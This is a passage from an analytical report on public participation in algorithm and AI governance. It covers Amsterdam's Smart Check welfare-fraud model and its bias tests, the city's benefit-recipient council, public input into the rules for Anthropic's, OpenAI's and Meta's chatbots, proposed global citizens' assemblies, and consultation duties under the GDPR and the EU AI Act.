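| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
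| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants were worse off on the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. An imperfect model can't produce equal results on all four measures if one group's applications actually contain more errors.

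Officials chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They also considered the share of flags that were wrong, but thought this measure was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

This was a judgement about values, and benefit recipients could have made it just as well as officials. Parents and social-work students had compared similar definitions in research on child-welfare tools, but there is no sign that Amsterdam asked recipients to do so. The city's measure also tests only whether groups share the burden of wrongful flags equally, not whether that burden is justified. A model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would pass.

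### The Participation Council's advice

Dutch cities rarely ask benefit recipients about such systems. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 thesis on Rotterdam, notes that people whose data a city uses usually receive no explanation or invitation to take part. Amsterdam already had a body it could ask, because Dutch law requires cities to involve recipients in welfare policy.

This was the Participation Council. The city ordinance that set it up, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), limited it to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients, and most of the others were for organisations representing them, including trade unions. It had a secretary, an annual budget that covered training, and a regular meeting with the head of the department. The city also had to ensure that the department did not disadvantage recipients for being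 members, which partly answers the worry about speaking openly that came up in the hospital groups. But the Participation Council could only advise. The city's executive had to consider its advice expressly but could then reject it, which put members no higher than the middle of Arnstein's ladder.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the members in autumn 2021. They explained its purpose, the data it used, their analysis of bias and how caseworkers' jobs would change. The members asked questions and later discussed the plan among themselves. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said the members wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them. They were still not persuaded after two more meetings.

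In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises three reasons. The members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. And they considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find so few irregularities. Their letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

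An example with invented error rates illustrates the last point. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. Suppose an algorithm catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 970. It would flag 121 people, of whom 97, or 80%, had committed no fraud. If caseworkers alone would have caught 18 of the 30, the city would have profiled 1,000 people to catch six more. Even with half as many false alarms, the algorithm would flag about two innocent people for every fraudulent one.

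Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that might leave someone in debt later, so the city could reply that counting only fraud is too narrow. If 100 of the 1,000 applications contained a serious error of any kind, the same algorithm would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 90 others. That is a much better result, although the city could correct many honest mistakes with a phone call instead of an investigation.

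### Advice on design and advice to stop

The city acted on part of the letter but did not follow its advice to stop. The development team removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, reduced the number of variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly.

The members' letter gave the unfair variables as one reason to stop the project, but the team treated them as faults to repair. An organisation that intends to finish a project accepts advice on its design much more readily than advice to abandon it. A data scientist can delete a variable in an afternoon and point to the deletion as proof that the city listened. Changing the variables could not have answered the other two objections, because the share of fraudulent applications would have stayed the same and the city council would still have had no vote.

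Participants who oppose a system may help to legitimise it by suggesting improvements, but if they refuse, they give up the only influence they are likely to have. The Participation Council first explained what was wrong with the variables and advised the city to stop, then took no further part in the project.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved. He thought they were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right that no version would have satisfied them, but that doesn't make their reasons bad. He joined the team only after they had given their advice. The other bodies the journalists list, including the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all approved the project, but none of their staff risked being investigated for welfare fraud.

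Elected politicians had little say either. City councillors first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval. The Participation Council had complained about a lack of democratic control a year earlier.

### Bias removed and bias returned

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nationality and gender were not among its inputs, so other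 characteristics must have served as proxies for them. Removing a sensitive variable, as the Participation Council had suggested for age, is therefore not enough to prevent bias.

The city also checked its caseworkers for the same bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose past investigations found an error for 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants. If each of the 60 non-Western cases with an error counts as five-sixths of a case, and each of the 40 without one counts as one and a quarter, both totals come to 50. For Western applicants, the weights are swapped, so the 40 cases with an error and the 60 without one also total 50 each. Errors are then equally common in both groups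 in the weighted data, which makes the model less likely to associate one group with errors.

This worked on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The difference between men and women remained, and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

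Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city, warned of this kind of problem in a letter. If the model wrongly flagged 20 of 200 migrants and 20 of 200 other applicants, it would look fair, but 16 of the 20 migrants could be women. If the team corrected that, it might find the same problem among migrant women in one part of the city, and the groups would soon become too small to test reliably. De Zwart told the journalists that the project was fundamentally a bad idea, even though the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend.

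### The pilot and its disputed results

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says it started in June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* ("Legal protection against risk profiling under the GDPR"; Çapkurt, 2025) cites the city's own evaluation, which found that the algorithm scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. For each flagged case, an employee went through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to refer the application to an investigator.

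The application form included a notice about the algorithm and let people opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they approved of it, because someone who urgently needs money may worry that opting out will look suspicious. Çapkurt adds that it is unclear whether the people the algorithm flagged ever learned why.

Accounts of how well it performed conflict.

| | City's research platform | Journalists |
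|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | Appeared to do better than the old method | No better than caseworkers |
| Needless flags | Fewer false positives | More people flagged, and too many of them wrongly |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women, Dutch nationals and parents more likely to receive a wrong flag |

Çapkurt's reading of the evaluation supports the city's account of the algorithm's effectiveness. The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. The employees with the checklist must have dismissed some flags, so the number of needless investigations could have fallen even if the algorithm flagged more people. The sources also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications separately. According to Lighthouse Reports, the algorithm completely replaced their screening. If so, the city could compare the algorithm only with results from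 another period.

The journalists' account of the number of flags is more convincing. The old process flagged about 7% of people, while the algorithm flagged 408 of 1,582, or 26%. Lighthouse Reports offers a likely explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how often ordinary applications have problems, and a threshold of 0.56 was too low. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% applied to the pilot, about 47 of the applications were fraudulent. Even if the algorithm caught them all, 361 of its 408 flags, or 88%, were for people who had committed no fraud.

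The journalists' figures on bias have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests for them, and repeating parts of the analysis did not produce exactly the same numbers. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the results.

According to those figures, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. In a pilot of this size, such a gap could arise by chance, so the pilot could not show whether the algorithm discriminated against women. For example, if half the applicants were women and the algorithm wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, a gap at least that large would have about a one in nine chance of occurring even if the algorithm treated both equally.

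### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. De Koning and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model.

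The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The estimate is rough because several existing teams had worked on Smart Check alongside their other duties.

A city council committee discussed the final evaluation in February 2024, and councillors held a technical session on it in March. On 17 April they agreed with the alderman's decision. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the committee's discussion to February 2023, but this must be an error, because the pilot had not begun by then and the alderman's letter about the evaluation is from 23 January 2024.

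Çapkurt criticises the alderman's reasoning, pointing out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty. She says the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. She is vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, which had approved the project, but her point is a good one, because the city could not have ruled out bias in its caseworkers' decisions either.

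### How much credit the members deserve

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check, and the city council's concerns, which matched those of the Participation Council, led to the end of the project. The journalists also report that feedback from Participation Council members led the team to drop variables, which gives the first claim some support. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the model with and without those variables, so it is unclear whether dropping them made Smart Check fairer.

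The second claim is much harder to support. The city ran the pilot after the members had told it to stop, and ended the project 20 months later because of what the pilot found. If the results had shown no difference between groups, the members would still have had their argument about proportionality, but the alderman would not have had his stated reason for stopping, and the city might well have carried on.

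They may have influenced him indirectly. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. A formal warning from benefit recipients probably made it harder to defend a biased system. But the childcare scandal, de Zwart's advice and critical city councillors had the same effect, and the surviving accounts do not show how much each contributed. Internal drafts of the decision, or an interview with the alderman about what he did with the March 2022 letter, would be better evidence than the similarity between the advice and the outcome.

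The members deserve credit for identifying discrimination as a serious risk before the city's first full test, and van der Vliet was not surprised by the result. If the city had taken their advice in March 2022, it would have saved whatever it spent after that date, but it would not have learned how biased its caseworkers were.

### Back to the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it did not make the process fair. The city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

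When the journalists asked van der Vliet about the caseworkers' bias, she said her group had always maintained that the existing system discriminated. The members had never defended the old process, so it would be unfair to blame them for its return. But their reply doesn't help a woman whom a caseworker wrongly sends to an investigator. The city could help her without an algorithm, for example by having a second caseworker check a random sample of applications without knowing the first one's decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

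Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every change that might affect their payments, and they felt the city distrusted them. Some of this was beyond Amsterdam's control. A city spokesperson said the national system creates distrust and obliges cities to punish people. But the city did choose what to build, and De Zwart asked why it had not made an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance and don't apply for it. Such a tool would also make mistakes, but people flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

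Bodaar has since said that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the algorithm as out of use. The entry still includes claims made before the pilot that the model selects cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally. It does not mention the pilot's results or the Participation Council's advice.

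### What replaced the Participation Council

The Participation Council, which had first advised ending Smart Check, no longer existed when city councillors confirmed the end of the algorithm in April 2024. The city's executive had proposed abolishing the Participation Council on 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman's announcement, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) gives the reason that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. The decision does not connect the abolition with Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of a link.

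For the next year the city had no standing council of recipients and consulted organisations that represented them. In January 2025 it created the Advisory Council on the Participation Act, named after the national law on social assistance. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) provides for six to twelve members and an independent chair. City staff must explain policy questions to the members and can draft the council's advice as the members wish. This could save the volunteers a lot of work, but would be awkward if they wanted to tell the same department to abandon a project.

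The executive also has more control over who joins. It appointed members of the old body too, but normally from candidates the existing members had nominated. Under the new rules, it recruits the first group, chooses the chair and appoints half of the committee that nominates later members. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone with experience of advising the city on an algorithm.

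In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened membership of the advisory council to former recipients, professionals and volunteers with relevant experience. The city aims to keep at least six places for current recipients or their representatives. It is unclear whether the city has appointed anyone yet. The executive must still explicitly consider advice that arrives on time, and can still reject advice to stop.

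## Public input into the rules for chatbots

Amsterdam knew whose applications its algorithm would score, so it could consult benefit recipients. A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot can't identify the people its product affects as easily. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. ChatGPT also affects people who never use it, such as a teacher whose pupils use it for homework.

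A company's rules for its chatbot influence whether the chatbot takes sides on abortion, writes erotica or detects that someone may be suicidal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked samples of the public about rules for their products.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic has trained its chatbot, Claude, partly with a method called *Constitutional AI*. A model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called the constitution. Training then makes answers of that kind more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried taking the principles from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles chosen this way.

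A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its records did not allow matching by race. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed many people whom chatbots would soon affect.

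Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large consultations. Taiwan has used it on questions such as how to regulate Uber (Fortune, 2023). People vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any.

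Participants proposed 1,127 statements, which the team cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not put into effect. For example, the team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. This made technical sense, but it meant participants could influence only how the chatbot answered, not what Anthropic built. Participants cast 38,252 votes. Each was required to vote on 30 statements, and the average participant voted on only a few more, or roughly an eighth of the final list in total.

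Polis draws a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. It uses *principal component analysis*, which condenses many votes into a few numbers that capture the main differences between voters. It then uses *k-means clustering* to divide the map into opinion groups, each made up of people who are close together on it. Polis found two groups, which the paper reports as having 708 and 386 people. The total is 92 more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper does not explain the difference.

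**Selecting statements.** The team wanted statements that both groups supported, so it scored each one by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

support across groups = (probability that a member of group A agrees) × (probability that a member of group B agrees)

With more groups, the formula has more terms. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* suggests estimating each probability as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), so that the estimate is one half before anyone votes. The table applies this to two invented statements.

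| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Support across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should give blunt opinions on politics | 98 of 98 agree (0.99) | 29 of 48 agree (0.60) | 87% agree | 0.59 |
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 84 of 98 agree (0.85) | 43 of 48 agree (0.88) | 87% agree | 0.75 |

The two statements would tie in an ordinary vote. Here the second wins easily, because multiplying the groups' levels of agreement lets one reluctant group lower the score. Under the food charity's Borda count, by contrast, a large group's enthusiasm can outweigh a small group's dislike. The formula partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule. But it protects only groups that the software detects. Blind people, for example, might disagree with everyone else about three statements that matter greatly to them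 and still not be detected as a group. The number of groups also affects the scores, since 85% agreement in every group produces a score of 0.72 with two groups but 0.61 with three.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. The lowest score accepted was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70, so more than half of the statements were rejected. Matching the length made the training more likely to work and the comparison fairer, but the number of public ideas included then depended on the length of the company's document. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the selection dropped controversial questions, such as whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first.

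The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions to form a constitution. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

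### How the two models differed

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

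The Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess, come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time, so the raters found Anthropic's version very slightly more harmless. (The paper's text calls this measure harmlessness, but its table of results says "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.)

The clearest difference was in social bias. One test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information for a fair answer. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, where the improvement was comparatively large. The principle about accessibility may explain that improvement, but only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

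The public's model also resembled Americans' political opinions less, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal, even though Americans wrote its constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which real people answering a survey seldom do. The participants had asked for impartiality, which people can want from a chatbot without being impartial themselves. The model was more forthcoming on questions of evidence. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

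None of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The method also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as when an honest answer would upset someone.

The researchers were encouraged by how much participants agreed. They measured division on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median statement scored 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. However, it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be respectful, and people who do may still disagree about whether it should correct a user's religious beliefs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing future participants examples of the model's behaviour.

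### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

OpenAI began by paying others to develop methods. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Their projects included discussions in online chat rooms, focus groups, and language models that led discussions or summarised the results. Suresh and colleagues found that many of these projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use the findings. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

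OpenAI later asked the public about its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, gives a fuller account of a later exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

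Each participant saw between five and 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. Without having read the Model Spec, they ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree about 50% of the time. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 interprets the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so the model may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

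Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Concrete examples revealed differences that may not have shown up with Anthropic's short statements.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The second method wouldn't work for a million people, because a researcher couldn't read all their responses.

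OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some of them. One adopted change reworded the rule on political content, according to a software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected a proposal on political content tailored to particular audiences and postponed a decision on erotica.

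OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution. A tailored political message may seem harmless in one conversation, but a campaign could send millions of them. Participants judged each answer separately, so nobody asked them to weigh erotica against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI could have explained these risks to the participants and asked them again. Instead, its staff made the decision and did not check the final wording with the people whose views it was supposed to reflect. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept public proposals about its highest-level rules, which users and other companies can't override.

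### Meta's forums and Anthropic's later rules

Meta's *community forums* gave people more of a chance to discuss the issues. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries talked in small online groups about bullying in virtual reality. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the forum. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two more, each with over 1,000 people, on generative AI. The subjects included how open chatbots should be with users, how they should deal with cultural differences and how long companies should keep data.

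It is unclear what Meta did with the results, and no published account seems to trace a particular rule for its chatbots to the forums. In September 2025, after press reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI, the Stanford lab's associate director, Alice Siu (2025), complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group often sets such rules behind closed doors. Her criticism covers the whole industry, but it suggests that the forums had not opened Meta's ordinary decisions to the public.

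Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. The document mainly explains how Claude should act and why, whereas the old one was a list of separate principles. This would make the 2023 method harder to repeat, because a vote can select statements but can't combine them into a consistent argument. The public could still comment on a draft or discuss its hardest cases.

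In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. A company can learn what people want from such interviews, but they don't give anyone a say in a particular rule.

The companies' more recent joint rules do not appear to involve the public either. In late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate safety tests and incident reporting. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies will fund it themselves. They modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but unlike that body, it does not answer to a government agency.

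### What participants learned and decided

Voting on 30 or 40 statements takes little analysis and no deliberation. Participants in Anthropic's experiment didn't hear from witnesses, examine the model or have to answer anyone who disagreed with them. OpenAI asked people for their reasons, which is more demanding, but participants gave these to the company and not to each other. Neither company reports testing whether participants understood chatbots better afterwards.

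Taiwan used a more deliberative method in 2024 to address fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose a group of 447 people that resembled the population. They met in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the other nine. This rule requires people to listen and give reasons, though it may also favour persuasive speakers and inoffensive ideas.

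Of the four kinds of change, the company programmes mainly show a change in design. Anthropic's experiment provides the best evidence because its two models differed only in their constitutions. However, Huang and colleagues built those models for research. OpenAI changed a document that guides its products, but the new wording is not proof that the chatbot behaves differently. None of the programmes let the public decide whether to release a model, and there is no evidence that they improved users' lives.

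The company kept the final decision in every case. Suresh and colleagues rate such exercises on a scale from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. They place public rule-writing at "inclusion" for its goals and choice of participants, but only at "consultation" for what is at stake and how people take part. Those ratings would put it no higher than the middle of Arnstein's ladder.

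### Can the public shape a general model?

Suresh and colleagues argue that better surveys would not solve the problem, because models intended for almost every purpose have a *participatory ceiling*, a limit on how much power the people affected can have over them. One reason is that companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that people know most about their own circumstances, but a general model needs rules that apply everywhere, and this would remain true even if a government or a charity were in charge. For example, a teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

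They propose that people take part at three levels, named after the parts of a floor. The *foundation* is the general model. Above it, the *subfloor* is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, controlled by charities, unions or local governments. The *surface* is a particular use, such as a program that one clinic wants to buy.

Suppose that several hospitals and clinics want software that listens to doctors and patients and writes up their conversations. At the subfloor, the layer shared by organisations in one field, patients' organisations could collect speech in dialects that such software often misunderstands, and test whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of patients. A Black patients' organisation might ask midwives which errors would be most dangerous in maternity care. Staff and patients at each clinic could then use the results to decide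 whether to accept or refuse the software, and small clinics would not have to repeat the tests.

Groups at the subfloor could also pressure the company that makes the general model. One journalist can't stop a company from training a model on her articles, but a union of media workers might negotiate payment for all its members.

These cases are hypothetical, and the proposal has drawbacks. Someone has to pay the patients' organisations for years of work, and a company could make their tests out of date by changing the general model. Many people also use chatbots directly, with no hospital or school between them and the company. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain, for example, gets an answer that depends on rules no clinic has discussed.

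The best argument for broad public input comes from OpenAI, which says that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and that a model's default behaviour has a powerful influence even if users can adjust it. Huang and colleagues add that people may accept rules they dislike if the process for choosing them was fair. Suresh and colleagues argue that input into general models is not enough by itself. A sensible division would be to ask a broad sample of people about the defaults that everyone meets, and to give patients, teachers or journalists real power over uses in their own fields.

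### A worldwide consultation and an assembly on pace

Landemore wants much larger exercises that companies would not ultimately control. In August 2026 she proposed first using the most popular chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would summarise the answers as a draft within months. People from many countries would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. The result would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations.

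Landemore recognises that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers have their own values. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But women had to campaign for a long time to get the vote, and a draft that AI companies adopted next year could influence their products well before a global assembly met.

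The following month, Landemore and Tang (2026) applied the idea to how fast companies should develop AI, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slower pace, but each company and each government fears that its rivals won't slow down. Landemore and Tang compare this to a *stag hunt*, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will go after the hare if they expect someone else to leave.

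A small example with invented values shows why trust matters in such a situation. Suppose that a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing while its rival slows down at 3, racing when both do at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, then:

- slowing down is worth 4*p* on average
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2

Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Landemore and Tang want to raise that probability with inspectors who can see what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that inspectors working for the companies could reassure a rival government. They propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

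The argument depends on the payoff values. If racing while its rival slows down is worth 5 to the company, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no amount of trust will change that. A company or government that expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might well value racing this highly. Deterring it would then take a penalty for racing, which an assembly has no power to impose.

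An assembly would also depend on experts to tell it whether companies were keeping their promises. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information.

### The Citizens' Track

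A more gradual plan would bring public deliberation into meetings that governments already hold. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a rare opportunity for international cooperation at a time when others are shrinking. Campaigners launched the *Citizens' Track on AI* in Geneva that month, at an event organised by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and several other groups (Connected by Data, 2026).

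*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign's report by Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, asks the leaders of such meetings to create "docking points", where they must hear and consider what people have concluded elsewhere. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats for reaching those conclusions: short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. The plan draws on a similar track for climate policy that began at the COP30 conference.

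A village group could discuss AI in its own schools and clinics and still send its findings to Geneva, which would avoid some of the abstraction that Suresh and colleagues criticise. But the findings would lose much of their local detail if officials condensed hundreds of reports into a few pages. Docking points would guarantee only a hearing, and the Global Dialogue, where governments and others talk, has no power over companies. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for its community assemblies.

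## Legal rights to be consulted, and community ownership

The docking points that campaigners want for the Citizens' Track would depend on the goodwill of whoever hosts the next meeting. Consultation becomes a legal right when the law says whom an organisation must consult and when, and lets somebody intervene if it doesn't. People also need time, information and advice to prepare, or they will have little to say. European law on AI provides some of this.

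### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". It need not do so if that would harm commercial interests, public interests or security. In guidance issued in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities asked organisations to record their reasons if they consult nobody or go ahead against the views they receive.

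This right is narrower than the all-affected principle. On the imaginary hospital ward, the ranking uses the father's records, so his daughter could speak as his representative but not for herself. The organisation also largely decides what is appropriate.

The EU's AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which covers rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out when they use AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits. Organisations that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do so too. The article exempts AI for critical infrastructure, so the electricity system that the Brussels jury imagined might not need an assessment.

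Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. The organisation must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products.

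Article 27 does not require the organisation to speak to anyone in the groups it lists. That suggestion appears only in Recital 96, which says that organisations "could involve" representatives of those groups, independent experts and charities. Recitals explain the purpose of a law but create no duties. But the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), calls such engagement essential to the assessment.

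An office that buys a tool to screen benefit claims could therefore comply without meeting a claimant. Its staff might list wrongful refusal as a risk but overlook delays. In interviews by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025), many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI did not know how to assess its risks to rights systematically. Asking the people at risk would be one of the easier ways to identify those risks.

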